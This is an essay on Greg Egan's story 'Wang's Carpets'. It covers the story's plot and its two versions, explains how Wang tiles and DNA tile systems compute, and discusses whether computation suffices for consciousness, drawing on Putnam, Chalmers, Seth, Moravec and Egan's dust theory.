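# Greg Egan's "Wang's Carpets": minds computed in alien tiling patterns

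## The story and what its explorers find

"Wang's Carpets" is a science fiction story by the Australian writer Greg Egan. Its explorers are people who exist as software. In the ocean of a distant planet, they find a vast organism whose growth carries out a computation, and inside that computation, creatures that seem to think. The story is named after Hao Wang, a twentieth-century mathematician who showed that patterns of square tiles can compute.

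The story first appeared in 1995 in *New Legends*, an anthology edited by Greg Bear. Egan then reworked it as a chapter of his novel *Diaspora*, published in London in September 1997. His own list of publications shows the short version in six more English-language anthologies by 2006, and in translations into languages including Italian and Japanese. Hartwell and Cramer's *Greg Egan* (2010), an online version of their introduction from one of those anthologies, *The Hard SF Renaissance*, ranks the story among his finest, and most memorable for its picture of a naturally occurring program with life inside it. The story was also shortlisted for Australia's Aurealis Award but lost to another Egan story, "Luminous".

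### Software people and the outside world

In *Piffle interview* (Farr, 1997), Egan described the world of the novel as one in which most of human civilisation has moved inside computers, though some conscious software lives in robots and a few organic humans remain. In the 1995 story, the last organic humans died long ago. A polis is a community of people who exist as software, and its members are called citizens. The opening chapter of *Diaspora*, available separately as Egan's *Orphanogenesis* (1997), describes a polis called Konishi, a lattice of molecular switches two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra. There, an unconscious program grows new citizens from strings of instruction codes, much as an embryo grows from a genome. Other citizens began as humans who had their brains scanned. All citizens can copy themselves, sleep for centuries, take any shape they like and edit their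 own minds.

The polises disagree about what to do with that much freedom, and many have turned inward. The citizens of Ashton-Laval have a thousand ecologies and a trillion evolved species running at home. In the 1995 story (translated into Croatian as *Wangovi sagovi*, 2006), a friend from there asks the main character what he could hope to find among the stars that could not have grown in a computer. The characters call such people solipsists, using the word loosely for anyone who has lost interest in the physical world. As Egan pointed out to Carlos Pavón in 1998, solipsism strictly means the belief that nothing exists except oneself.

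The polis of Carter-Zimmerman takes the other side, and its charter commits citizens to understanding and respecting the universe. Citizens can run simulations, and nobody has ever been exiled for heresy, but they do judge each other's simulations. They consider a simulation good if it helps someone understand the physical world, and acceptable if it is merely convenient or pretty. They think a citizen whose simulations amount to denying that physical reality comes first should consider leaving. This position is awkward for people who are themselves programs, and Egan gets some comedy out of it. While his characters watch a launch through a viewpoint that mixes live data, extrapolation and fabrication, one of them wonders why they are bothering with the real launch at all.

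Carter-Zimmerman acts on the charter by copying itself a thousand times and sending the copies to a thousand stars. Each ship carries the whole polis of about twenty thousand people, most of whom choose to stay frozen unless they arrive somewhere that interests them. This is the "diaspora" of the novel's title.

### Three chimes

Paolo Venetti, a citizen about twelve hundred years old, lies in a ceremonial bath and waits to learn from a code of chimes which copy of himself he is. He hears three chimes, which mean that his copy has reached a planetary system with life. One chime would have meant that he was the Paolo who stayed on Earth, and two that he had reached a system without life. Four would have meant intelligent aliens, five a technological civilisation, and six a species that travels in space.

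Paolo has reached Vega, twenty-seven light years from Earth, after a three-century flight that took no time for him. Below the ship is Orpheus, Vega's only planet, which is a little larger and warmer than Earth and almost entirely covered by water. This is the first Carter-Zimmerman ship to reach a star (debris destroyed the one bound for Fomalhaut), and no one has ever found alien life. His lover Elena is there too. She had arranged not to wake at any other star if one of her copies found life, so every other Paolo in the diaspora will be without her.

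The scout probes in orbit can see the carpets only by the faint shadows they cast in Vega's neutrinos, at a resolution of about a metre. The carpets appear as grainy oblongs drifting in the deep water near the equator. Each grows to hundreds of metres, then breaks into dozens of pieces that start growing again. The obvious guess is that a carpet is a colony of single cells, something like giant kelp.

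After a close vote, the polis drops microprobes into the sea, and the first results disprove the kelp theory. Each carpet is a single molecule, a sheet of linked sugars a fifth of a millimetre thick, weighing twenty-five thousand tonnes and so heavily folded that from a distance it looks ten thousand times thicker than it is. The sheet is made of about twenty thousand kinds of small block, each roughly square in cross-section and bonded to its four neighbours. New blocks form along the edge wherever it touches the water. The sugars store information, speed up reactions, supply energy and hold the carpet together, functions that life on Earth divides among several sorts of molecule. The probes find no other life in the ocean, only carpets of different sizes.

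Paolo's friend Karpal, who used to live in a robot body, recognises the blocks as Wang tiles, which are squares with a colour on each side that can lie next to each other only if their touching sides match. In the carpets, interlocking shapes replace the colours. Karpal proposes the name "Wang's Carpets", and he, Paolo and a third friend, Hermann, adopt it privately because they doubt they could get the whole polis to vote for such an obscure name.

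At this point the mission has succeeded, but the discovery is rather flat. In the 1995 text, Paolo's father, Orlando, worries that people on Earth will not be much moved by a primitive sheet of carbohydrate. He says that at least the chemistry is new, and that if it had been DNA and proteins again, half of Carter-Zimmerman back home would have died of boredom.

### Inside the carpet

Karpal then arrives at Paolo's home, barely coherent. He has worked out that the carpets are universal computers, able to carry out any computation given the right starting data, and that they compute by growing. He shows Paolo a flattened diagram of a carpet growing row by row. Faint repeating patterns drift along the growing edge, sometimes colliding and sometimes passing through one another.

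The edge is only a line, but Karpal finds complex structure in it by applying a Fourier transform, a mathematical operation that breaks a complicated pattern into simple repeating ones of different sizes, roughly as a trained ear breaks a chord into notes. The edge yields more than a thousand of these components, each with information that the others lack. If each component is treated as a separate dimension, the patterns on the edge become objects in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, and things are moving about in that space.

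Karpal has picked out the sixteen dimensions that show the most detail and built a viewing environment from them. Paolo sees a meaningless blur and leaves at once. In the English text of the chapter, reposted online as Egan's *Wang's Carpets* (2015), he protests that "higher-dimensional mind games are strictly for the solipsists", and realises as he speaks that he sounds pompous. But he also wants to look. He runs a quick model of his own future behaviour and finds a ninety-three per cent chance that he will give in after agonising over it, so he gives in immediately, borrows the algorithm that Karpal used to reshape his own mind, and goes back.

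The blur resolves into a sea full of animals. There are branching tubes like swimming coral, floppy things like jellyfish, worms that break into slivers and recombine (not always from the same parts), stemless flowers and knots of claws. As it moves, each seems to take itself apart and rebuild itself at its leading surface, rather than gliding along as a solid object does. Karpal has saved for last a kind he calls squid. They are prodding each other with their tentacles, and he thinks they are gossiping. He has mapped the organ that serves as their brain and found that it contains models of other squid's minds and of the squid's own thoughts. "I'd call that consciousness, wouldn't you?" he asks. Paolo never answers, because he wants to know how Karpal could have kept all this to himself.

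Karpal chose to display a sixteen-dimensional slice of a space that has over a thousand dimensions, but some summaries wrongly say that the carpets contain a sixteen-dimensional universe. The vivid colours that Paolo sees may be Karpal's attempt to squeeze in some of what the slice leaves out. The explorers never try to make contact, though some summaries say that they try and fail. They read the carpets, run a copy of the growth on their own machines and watch. By the end of the 1995 version, Paolo expects the ethical problems of contact to occupy the polis for thousands of years, if the carpets and the squid last that long.

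### Why the squid are bad news

Carter-Zimmerman crossed space to show that the physical universe deserves more attention than invented worlds. The first alien minds it finds live in something very like an invented world. The squid cannot see the ocean of Orpheus or interact with it. They know each other by touch, in a space that has no location in the water. If nature has produced beings as cut off from the outside as the most inward-looking citizens on Earth, Carter-Zimmerman's distinction between reality and illusion begins to look like a local preference. Paolo says bitterly that they might as well have stayed at home and run simulations.

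Karpal replies that nobody at home would ever have come up with this. To him, the elaborate creatures of Ashton-Laval look feeble beside what was really out there, and only a voyage through real space could have found it. He has a point, because everything else still runs on the physical universe, and it is still the place to go for surprises. The squid are patterns in a sheet of sugar and would vanish with it, and the explorers learned about them by sending instruments to look. But the charter also rests on a judgement about how to live. Karpal's reply doesn't support that judgement, and the squid seem to get along perfectly well without knowing that there is an outside.

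In the 1995 version, emigration and suicide rose in the Earth copy of Carter-Zimmerman after the launch, and Orlando's Earth self ended his life about fifty years into the wait. Paolo fears that those who remain there will take the squid as a reason to withdraw from the physical universe for good. His shipmates surprise him by taking the news well. Orlando, still eager to win converts, soon starts composing an advertisement: "Travel through real space to witness a truly alien virtual reality."

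### The 1995 and 1997 versions

The plot is much the same in both versions, but the 1995 story includes a doctrine that the novel's chapter leaves out. Anthrocosmology holds that human consciousness created the universe. Its followers believe that space, time and physical law are just the simplest tidy explanation of human thought, and that this thought brought them into being. Most of the inward-looking polises like the idea because it means the physical universe deserves no more attention than a virtual world. Carter-Zimmerman badly wants to prove the doctrine false.

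Alien life alone does not refute anthrocosmology. In Egan's account of the argument, a universe that explains human beings must have physical laws that permit life, and those laws will also produce life elsewhere as a by-product. An anthrocosmologist can therefore accept that the carpets are alive without giving up the doctrine. Its only testable prediction is that no one will ever meet unrelated alien minds that observe and make sense of this same universe. On this view, two kinds of consciousness with separate origins would have almost no chance of arriving at identical physics, so an alien mind would build a universe of its own.

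The squid are a frustrating test of anthrocosmology. They may well be minds, and they have no kinship with humans, but they don't perceive the universe that humans do, so their perceptions neither support the human account of the cosmos nor count against it. An anthrocosmologist could even claim them as a success, since the doctrine would lead one to expect an alien mind to be shut up in a cosmos of its own. The 1995 story ends with Paolo looking out at the galaxy, unable to believe that all of it exists only as an answer to human questions, but admitting that the matter is still open.

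In the novel the voyage has a different cause. Egan told Farr that a violent astrophysical event ravages the organic humans and sends the survivors in search of an explanation and a refuge, so the explorers no longer need a philosophical enemy as a reason to leave. Egan may also have tired of the idea of a universe that makes sense only from the standpoint of a conscious observer. He had already built such universes in two earlier novels, *Permutation City* and *Distress*, and he told Pavón in 1998 that he had written as much about that possibility as he wanted to, at least for a while. This link is a guess, because he was not speaking of this chapter in particular.

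The chapter ends on a lighter note, with Elena sending a copy of herself by maser to look for stranger worlds. Paolo asks her plaintively where to find aliens that people can meet, talk to and learn from. She does not know, but then she laughs, because it occurs to her that the squid may be asking the same thing. In her joke, the squid share the explorers' loneliness. She also takes for granted what Paolo declined to say earlier, that the squid can wonder about anything at all.

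Hartwell and Cramer read the story as a quarrel between people who think that language constructs the world and people who think that words refer to a real universe, and they say Egan sides with science. His sympathies are surely there, but the change of ending affects how far one can accept their reading, since the 1995 version ends without a verdict. In both versions, Paolo sees the squid only because he gives up a prejudice against abstract spaces that his own side taught him. Egan's remark to Pavón about *Diaspora* fits this scene better. He said that people who ignore the external world for an abstract life of the mind run certain risks, but that abstraction can also be the key to the physical world.

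Karpal claims that the squid are conscious, meaning that they have experiences. A simulation is a computation set up so that its steps stand for the steps of some other system. The carpets fit that definition badly, because nobody set them up and the squid do not stand for any other squid. If the squid have minds, those minds originated in the computation. Karpal's claim raises the question of whether a mind could run on anything with the right organisation, even a sheet of sugar. It also raises the questions of what a computation must do to count as a mind, whether Karpal has seen the squid do it, and, if he has, what the explorers owe them.

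## How a growing sheet of tiles computes, and what that shows about substrate independence

A sheet of sugar could hold a mind only if it could compute. Mathematicians showed in the 1960s that a sheet of Wang tiles can. These are squares whose touching sides must match in colour. A set has a finite number of designs and an unlimited supply of each, and the tiles can't be rotated or turned over.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell at a time and is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the head reads the symbol beneath it, and a fixed list of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Given enough tape, some machine of this kind can carry out any calculation a person could do on paper by following a procedure.

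Tiles can imitate a Turing machine by having each row represent the machine's tape at one moment and the row above it represent the tape one step later.

### Adding one with six tiles

Someone adding 1 to the binary number 1011 (eleven) by hand starts with a carry at the rightmost digit. The carry turns each 1 it meets into 0 and moves one place left until it reaches a 0, which it turns into 1, and then it stops. The answer is 1100, or twelve.

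Write C1 for a 1 with the carry on it and C0 for a 0 with the carry on it. These two, along with plain 0 and 1, are the colours on the bottoms and tops of the tiles. The left and right sides need only two colours, "blank" and "carry". Six tiles are enough:

| Tile | Bottom | Right | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 0 | 0 | blank | 0 | blank |
| Copy 1 | 1 | blank | 1 | blank |
| Clear and pass | C1 | blank | 0 | carry |
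| Receive on 0 | 0 | carry | C0 | blank |
| Receive on 1 | 1 | carry | C1 | blank |
| Set and stop | C0 | blank | 1 | blank |

The starting edge reads 1 0 1 C1, and the border on the far right is blank all the way up. Now lay a row of tiles on this edge from right to left. The first tile needs C1 on its bottom, and only "clear and pass" has that. Its top is 0 and its left side is "carry", so the next tile needs 1 below and "carry" on the right, which only "receive on 1" can supply. The third position needs 0 and blank, so it takes "copy 0", and the last needs 1 and blank, so it takes "copy 1". The tops of the four tiles now read 1 0 C1 0. Two more rows finish the sum (read upwards from the bottom line):

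```
1   1   0   0
1   C0  0   0
1   0   C1  0
1   0   1   C1
```

Any further row can only copy the answer. Whoever lays the tiles needs no arithmetic, because every position has a known colour below it and a known colour to its right, and no two of the six tiles have the same pair of colours on those sides. At most one tile ever fits. (Starting from 1111, the carry would run off the left end, so that sum needs an extra 0 in front.)

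The same construction works for every Turing machine. It uses a copying tile for each symbol, an acting tile for each rule, and a receiving tile for each combination of symbol, state and direction in which the head can arrive. A machine has finitely many of each, so the set of tiles is finite.

### What Wang and Berger proved

In Egan's chapter, Karpal credits the whole idea to a powerful theorem of Hao Wang's, which simplifies the history. Wang introduced the tiles in 1961, in work on getting machines to prove theorems. He wrongly conjectured that any finite set of tiles able to fill the infinite plane could also fill it with a repeating pattern, like wallpaper. If he had been right, there would be a procedure for computing whether any given set of tiles fills the plane. In 1962 Kahr, Moore and Wang used tiles to imitate Turing machines, and proved that no such procedure exists for a version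 of the problem that restricts which tiles may lie along one diagonal.

Wang's student Robert Berger removed the restriction in 1966. He showed how to turn any Turing machine into a set of tiles that fills the plane exactly when the machine runs for ever. Turing had already proved that no general procedure can determine which machines run for ever, so none can determine which sets of tiles fill the plane. It also followed that some sets fill the plane only in patterns that never repeat. Berger's first example had 20,426 tiles. Egan gives his carpets about twenty thousand kinds of building block, which looks like a reference to Berger, though Karpal never mentions him.

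Karpal states the mathematics correctly. For any Turing machine, there is a set of Wang tiles that imitates it, as long as something supplies the first row. Hermann makes a mistake, even with the polis library's help. He says that Wang tiles will cover the plane if one picks the right tile at every step, but many sets cannot cover it whichever tiles one picks. For example, a set with only one tile, red on the left and blue on the right, cannot even make a row of two.

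### The carpet as a computer

In the adding example, no more than two cells change from one row to the next. Paolo expects the carpets to behave similarly and is puzzled that no two rows of the mosaic look remotely alike. Karpal explains that Wang's original example followed a standard Turing machine to keep the argument simple, whereas a carpet is more like "an arbitrary number of different computers with overlapping data". One might picture thousands of carries moving along the growing edge at once, each changing digits that others are about to read.

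Karpal compares this mess to a mammal's genome. At every level he finds Kauffman networks, which biologists use to model genes switching one another on and off, and he places the whole system on the border between frozen order and chaos. Egan uses this to explain why an organism with no predators or competitors would have so much computing power. When the planet was young and its ocean unstable, selection favoured chemistry that could adapt quickly. The carpets still have that chemistry, although the ocean has been fairly calm for a hundred million years.

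The sheet's second dimension works more like time than space. Only the growing edge is still computing, and the tiles behind it stay in place as a record of earlier edges. Chance collisions in the water sometimes produce neighbouring tiles whose borders don't match, and in Egan's chemistry both then disintegrate. Without some such safeguard, a wrong tile would become data for the next row and the error would spread.

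Karpal's larger claim, that the carpets are universal computers, is less impressive than it sounds. Universality describes what the tiles could compute with the right starting data. A laptop is universal too, but it can't play chess until someone installs a chess program. Even very simple systems can be universal. Cristopher Moore, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computing Consciousness* (2025). John Conway's programming language Fractran uses only a list of fractions and one whole number. The user multiplies the number by the first fraction on the list that gives another whole number, then starts again from the top with the result. Fractran can run any program that Python can. Strictly, a universal machine also needs unlimited storage, which neither a carpet nor a laptop has.

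Karpal therefore can't tell from the tiles' universality whether there are squid. That depends on the starting edge, and his evidence for it is weaker than his manner suggests. The probes mapped one complete fragment of carpet, but it kept growing while they worked, and he admits that the edges it began with are "largely guesswork". Egan doesn't say how closely Karpal's simulation matches the carpet in the water.

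### Tiles made of DNA

Researchers have made real molecules compute in a similar way. Woods, Doty and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly*, designed 355 tiles, each a short strand of DNA with four binding regions in place of coloured sides. A tile stays attached only if at least two regions match tiles already in place, just as two known colours fixed each tile in the adding example. The team folded DNA into a barrel-shaped seed carrying six bits of input, mixed it with the hundred or so tiles each program required, and kept the mixture at just under 51 °C for at least a day. Tiles attached to the seed and grew into a tube, and each new layer carried out one more step of the program. The team then opened the tubes and read the patterns with an atomic force microscope, which traces the shape of a surface with a fine tip.

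They ran 21 programs, including one that sorts bits and one that tests whether a number is a multiple of three. They tested another, which checks for an odd number of 1s, on all 64 possible inputs, and it was right every time. Across all the programs they counted 1,419 errors in about 4.6 million attachments, or 0.03 per cent. In DNA crystals from 2004, the rate had been between 1 and 10 per cent. Egan's carpets need their safeguard because even a rare error can carry into later layers. In one sorting run a stray 1 got in, and the layers above it sorted the extra 1 along with the others.

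These tubes are only six bits wide, so they are far from universal. One of the programs, Rule 110, updates each cell in a row according to its own value and its neighbours'. It becomes universal when the row is long enough, but the team ran it on three cells. Doty told Physics World, in *Reprogrammable self-assembly makes molecular computer*, that the limit came from the tubes' geometry and that better designs should handle many more bits.

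A more recent machine handles larger numbers but is less like a carpet. Stérin, Eshra and colleagues (2025), in *A Thermodynamically Favoured Molecular Computer*, lined up tiles along a single strand of DNA. Tiles come and go on the strand until all the neighbours match, because that arrangement has the lowest energy. No sheet grows, so no record of earlier steps remains. The machine ran ten programs, including one that added numbers up to 25 bits long, and the team could reuse it dozens of times. Petrack, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Thermodynamically Favoured Scaffolded DNA Computing by Sculpting the Energy Landscape*, report that the 25-bit sums take several hours and that the machine got stuck on a wrong answer for a tiny fraction of inputs. They also proved that machines of this design, however long the strand, can solve only problems that need very little working memory.

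### From computing to having a mind

A theorem shows that a suitable arrangement of tiles can compute anything computable, and chemists have built modest examples. Substrate independence is therefore about as secure as it could be for computation. Moore goes further, writing that "Any computation, and perhaps any consciousness, can 'run' on any substrate." The claim about consciousness depends on a separate premise, computational functionalism, which holds that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. No theorem about tiles supports that premise, and philosophers disagree about it. In a large 2020 survey of philosophers, only about a third of respondents accepted functionalism of any kind.

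In the best-known argument for substrate independence, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so her behaviour never changes. If silicon cannot support experience, her experience must either vanish at a single replacement, which seems absurd, or fade gradually. If it fades, at some stage she will look hard at a tomato and sincerely report a brilliant red while experiencing only a faint tinge, even though her reasoning and attention are working perfectly. The philosopher David Chalmers, who gave the argument this form in 1995, finds such a person very implausible. He concludes that her experience would stay the same.

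Chalmers allows that experience might come in degrees. His objection is that the woman in the middle would be badly wrong about experiences to which she is paying full attention. The essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, whose author doubts computational functionalism, points out that Chalmers rejects an easy misreading of the argument as a slippery slope, in which one chip makes no difference and so a billion chips make none.

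Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the view that two systems with the same organisation have the same experience. To apply it to a mind made of tile patterns, one must add that a computation can capture the organisation that matters. One must also show that the squid have the right sort of organisation, since they were not made by replacing parts of a brain.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that the chips could exist. Neurons signal partly by releasing nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties their signalling to their metabolism. If chips cannot reproduce all this, the woman's behaviour will change as the surgeons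 proceed, and we need not conclude that her experience stays the same. This is a good objection to moving straight from the thought experiment to real silicon, but it does not refute Chalmers's conclusion, which concerns what would follow if the match were exact. It also hardly applies to the squid, because their organisation consists of tile patterns, which another computer can copy exactly without having to reproduce any chemistry.

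Seth also repeats Ned Block's complaint that the argument assumes its conclusion, since anyone who thinks the material matters will expect experience to change during the operation. The same essay replies that philosophers ordinarily test theories against judgements about imagined cases, and adds that Block has changed his mind. The reply seems fair, but the argument then depends entirely on how strange one finds the woman partway through the operation.

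A further objection, about timing, applies more directly to the carpets. Seth points out that a Turing machine's computation depends on the order of its steps and not on how long they take, whereas brains may rely on precise timing and on continuous electrical fields. A row of tiles can take a second or a week to form without affecting the result. If consciousness depends on physical timing, the squid lack something they need to be conscious, and no arrangement of tiles can supply it. Seth doesn't prove that consciousness depends on timing, but the replacement argument doesn't rule it out, because a chip that matched a neuron exactly would also match its timing.

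Seth also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." The simplest form of this warning doesn't apply to the squid, because they are not simulations of anything. But he would still ask why computation should be enough to produce experience.

His own proposal is biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, and emotions are predictions that help keep the body within safe limits. Even single cells work to stay alive by continually rebuilding themselves from their surroundings and maintaining a boundary against them, which computers do not do. Seth does not require carbon, and a carpet is made of carbon compounds anyway. It also grows and reproduces, so he could easily count it as alive.

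The squid are harder for a biological naturalist to place. They depend on the carpet's chemistry but have none of their own, and as they move they rebuild a pattern, not a body. He could consistently accept that the carpet might be conscious and deny that the squid are. Egan's characters never consider that possibility.

Seth's critics mostly ask why life should matter so much. In a commentary that the essay quotes, the philosopher Matthias Michel points out that people also need their living bodies to digest food and fight infections, but do both unconsciously. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner thinks that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Reichert (2025) finds the case inconclusive in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, though he does not defend computational functionalism. Godfrey-Smith (2025), a supporter, calls the reliance on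 prediction "probably a wrong turn" in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, so the general view could survive if Seth's version fails.

Functionalists can also reply by appealing to aliens. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, argues that sophisticated species have probably evolved elsewhere in many different materials, and that it would be suspiciously convenient if only those built like humans were conscious. Anyone who grants this must explain why some differences in material matter and others don't. Schwitzgebel thinks the burden of proof falls on the biological naturalist, but he doesn't claim that biological naturalism is impossible. His aliens also have bodies and act in the physical world, so someone could accept his argument and still doubt that the squid are conscious.

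"Wang's Carpets" cannot help settle whether computation is sufficient for consciousness, because everyone in it who might raise the question is software. Paolo could not deny that it is sufficient without denying that he is conscious. When he asks Karpal whether the squid are conscious, he is asking about how they are organised, and nobody in the story objects that they are only sugar. Egan takes computational functionalism for granted and explores what follows, but he does not suppose that every intelligent program has a mind. The explorers gather to look at the first data from the ocean in the Heart, which is run by software that Egan describes as non-sentient, though it is intelligent enough to guess what its visitors want.

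## When a computation counts as a mind

Even if Egan is right that running the right computation is enough for having a mind, Karpal could still be wrong about the squid in two ways. The carpet might not run the computation he reads in it, or that computation might not be a mind.

### Putnam's rock

Paolo has doubts before he sees a squid. When Karpal tells him that growing tiles can compute, he politely agrees, but adds that the water molecules around the carpets are computing too, because every physical process does some kind of arithmetic. Karpal replies only that the carpets are not quite the same as random molecular motion. Egan doesn't pursue Paolo's point, but philosophers have taken it much further.

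The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the view that everything performs some computation or other "limited pancomputationalism". This weak version of pancomputationalism is harmless, since water might compute one thing and the carpet another, with squid only in the carpet. But if everything performs every computation, the water also contains squid, along with every other possible mind, and Karpal has discovered nothing about the carpets.

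Hilary Putnam, who had done much to popularize functionalism, argued for something close to this in 1988. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it slightly. A very simple machine might just alternate between two states, A and B. If we label all the rock's states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and all its states during the other minutes "B", the rock goes through ABABABA, exactly as the machine would. The method works for any machine that takes no input, since we can list the states it would pass through and match them in order to stages in the rock's history. So if running the right program is enough for a mind, the rock has a mind.

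The philosopher John Searle made much the same point in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He described the wall behind him as running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the same structure as the program. Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall. His deeper complaint was that nothing in physics makes a state a symbol until somebody treats it as one. If so, Karpal assigned the squid to the tiles rather than finding them there.

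Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. A system that runs a program must go from the state for A to the state for B however it reached A. It must also get the program's other steps right, including those that don't come up in a given run. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state with no label. The six adding tiles turn 1011 into 1100 and would have correctly produced 1010 if the starting edge had held 1001, whereas a rock whose stages are labeled with the first sum gives no answer to the second.

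Chalmers then found that this condition was too easy to meet. Under it, a rock with a clock and a dial inside would implement any machine without inputs, because the clock guarantees a reliable sequence and the spare positions on the dial can stand for the unused states. He proposed describing a mind's computation as many parts that affect one another, with a separate physical region for each part. A rigged system could still pass, but only if every region kept a record of what all the others had done. With three parts, such a system would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in a hundred steps. No real rock qualifies, because a mind would need far more than three parts.

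The carpet qualifies, at least as a computer that follows the tile rules. Each tile occupies its own patch, its neighbors determine what it can be, and a different starting edge would have grown into a different sheet under the same rules. The water may do arithmetic, but it doesn't follow the tile rules.

### Were the squid there before Karpal looked?

Nobody can point to a squid on the growing edge. The Fourier transform that reveals them takes a row of N numbers and gives back N others:

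```
X(k) = sum over n of x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)
```

Each X(k) measures how strongly the row contains a wave that repeats k times along its length. The row 1 0 1 0 becomes 2 0 2 0, meaning a constant level plus a wave that repeats twice. A similar formula turns 2 0 2 0 back into 1 0 1 0, so the transform neither adds nor loses information. But it changes what counts as close together. The row 1 0 0 0, with a single mark, becomes 1 1 1 1, an equal amount of every wave. Similarly, something compact in the squid's space can extend along the whole edge of the carpet.

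In Egan's chapter, Karpal explains that each dimension of the space is roughly like a wavelength, and that a position along it reflects which tiles a pattern uses. Each creature is a cluster of a few billion patterns. Karpal also admits that his rules for making the creatures visible are ad hoc, since their world has nothing like light. Paolo is therefore looking at something Karpal partly invented, which raises the question of how much he invented.

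Chalmers's rule about separate regions is also hard to apply to a squid, because the parts of its mind all overlap along the same edge. Chalmers suspected that the rule was too strict, since ordinary computers also move data around in memory. He suggested handling such cases in two stages, in which the physical system runs one computation in the strict sense and a purely mathematical relation connects that computation to another. This suits the carpet well, since the edge runs the tile rules and Karpal's decoding is the mathematical relation. But if any relation is allowed, however contrived, Putnam's rock would again count as running any computation.

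The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers a useful test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He imagines someone trying to use a waterfall to choose chess moves. That person has to translate the position on the board into a state of the waterfall, then translate the result back into a move. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) explains Aaronson's conjecture that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and needs similar computing resources. If so, the translation does all the computation needed to choose the moves.

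The carpets, rather than Karpal's translation, seem to compute the squid's lives. Karpal applies the same rule to every row, and he can decode the next row without knowing what a squid will do next. Someone writing a table to translate a rock's states into squid would need a new entry for every moment, and would have to work out the squid's whole life first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two proposals that make a similar distinction. Jack Copeland requires the translation to stay fixed while the system runs, and Millhouse prefers the translation that the shortest program can carry out. Karpal's translation probably does well by both standards, though Egan never says how long Karpal's program is. Karpal did choose which sixteen dimensions to display, but that choice is more likely to hide creatures than to produce false ones that persist.

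The patterns also affect one another. In a medium where waves only add together, each wave would continue unchanged by the others, and nothing would ever happen in the squid's space. In the carpet, some patterns pass through each other but others collide and change, and one squid's touch alters what happens inside another. If Karpal has read the patterns correctly, they would behave this way even if no ship had ever come to Orpheus, which is good reason to think that the squid existed before he looked. A functionalist can accept Searle's claim that "computation" is only our description, because functionalism is concerned with how the patterns act on each other.

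Karpal only watches the simulated squid in the story, but he could check this more directly by moving one squid out of another's reach and seeing whether both behaved accordingly. That would apply Chalmers's condition to the squid as well as to the tiles.

### Minds in rocks and dust

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec sees no reason to exclude contrived translations. A decoding that is impractical today may be easy for someone cleverer tomorrow, so he proposes accepting every mathematically possible decoding, including those that use giant tables. On this view, with the right table, the jostling of atoms in a rock is the working of a self-aware mind. We will almost certainly never find that mind, but Moravec thinks this makes no difference to it, because it makes sense to itself.

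Moravec compares the set of all decodings to a library that holds every possible book. Finding a wonderful story there means choosing it letter by letter, which is as much work as writing it. This is very close to Aaronson's complaint about the waterfall. Moravec answers that the difficulty is entirely ours, since a character inside one of the books doesn't need a reader. But even if minds need no outside observers, a possible decoding may not be enough to make a mind. If it were enough, any bucket of seawater on Earth would contain the squid that Carter-Zimmerman found in the carpets.

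Egan had based his novel *Permutation City* (1994) on a similar idea. In it, Paul Durham runs a software copy of himself and computes its mental states out of order, and the copy notices nothing odd. According to the novel's "dust theory", the states of a mind could be scattered through space and time and still make up a life, even if no computer produced them in sequence.

In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers posted in 2007, Egan says he takes the idea "not very seriously". He grants that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the copy's final state would be the same however the computer reached it. He also concedes that a computer almost certainly couldn't compute a later state of a simulated brain without first computing the states in between. But he has yet to hear a purely logical refutation. Some readers object that the states of a conscious mind must cause one another,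 as Chalmers would also say. Egan answers that the whole point of the theory is that causation is nothing more than correlation between states. Chalmers's condition also covers what would happen in cases that never arise, and a list of actual correlations doesn't. But a believer in the dust theory will deny that the world contains anything beyond those correlations.

Egan doubts that every arrangement of dust containing observers is real, because observers surrounded by chaos would then vastly outnumber observers in a world with uniform laws. Our world is far more orderly than it needs to be to contain us. This is decent evidence against the idea, provided we should expect to be the more common kind of observer. Moravec had already offered a different way of counting. He thought we should expect to find ourselves in the simplest world that could produce us, because it depends on the fewest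 specific conditions. He doesn't show that simplicity is the right measure, and Egan doesn't show how to count arrangements of dust, so the argument remains unfinished.

### Does a finished carpet think?

The sheet is a record of its own earlier edges, so it may preserve every detail of a squid's life after the squid is gone. Moravec holds that a record has the same standing as a live simulation, because each is a way of viewing a mind that exists independently as a mathematical object. Chalmers disagrees. He says a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he did, but it would not be a cognitive system, because it could not have gone through a different one.

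The old part of the carpet is like the videotape. Swapping one of its tiles would not change what the squid in the next row did, because that row has already formed. Suppose a chemist copied a finished carpet tile by tile from a plan, beginning in the middle. The copy and the original would be identical sheets of sugar. But if Chalmers is right, squid once lived in the original and never in the copy. This seems odd only if one thinks the mind belonged to the sheet rather than to the process of its growth.

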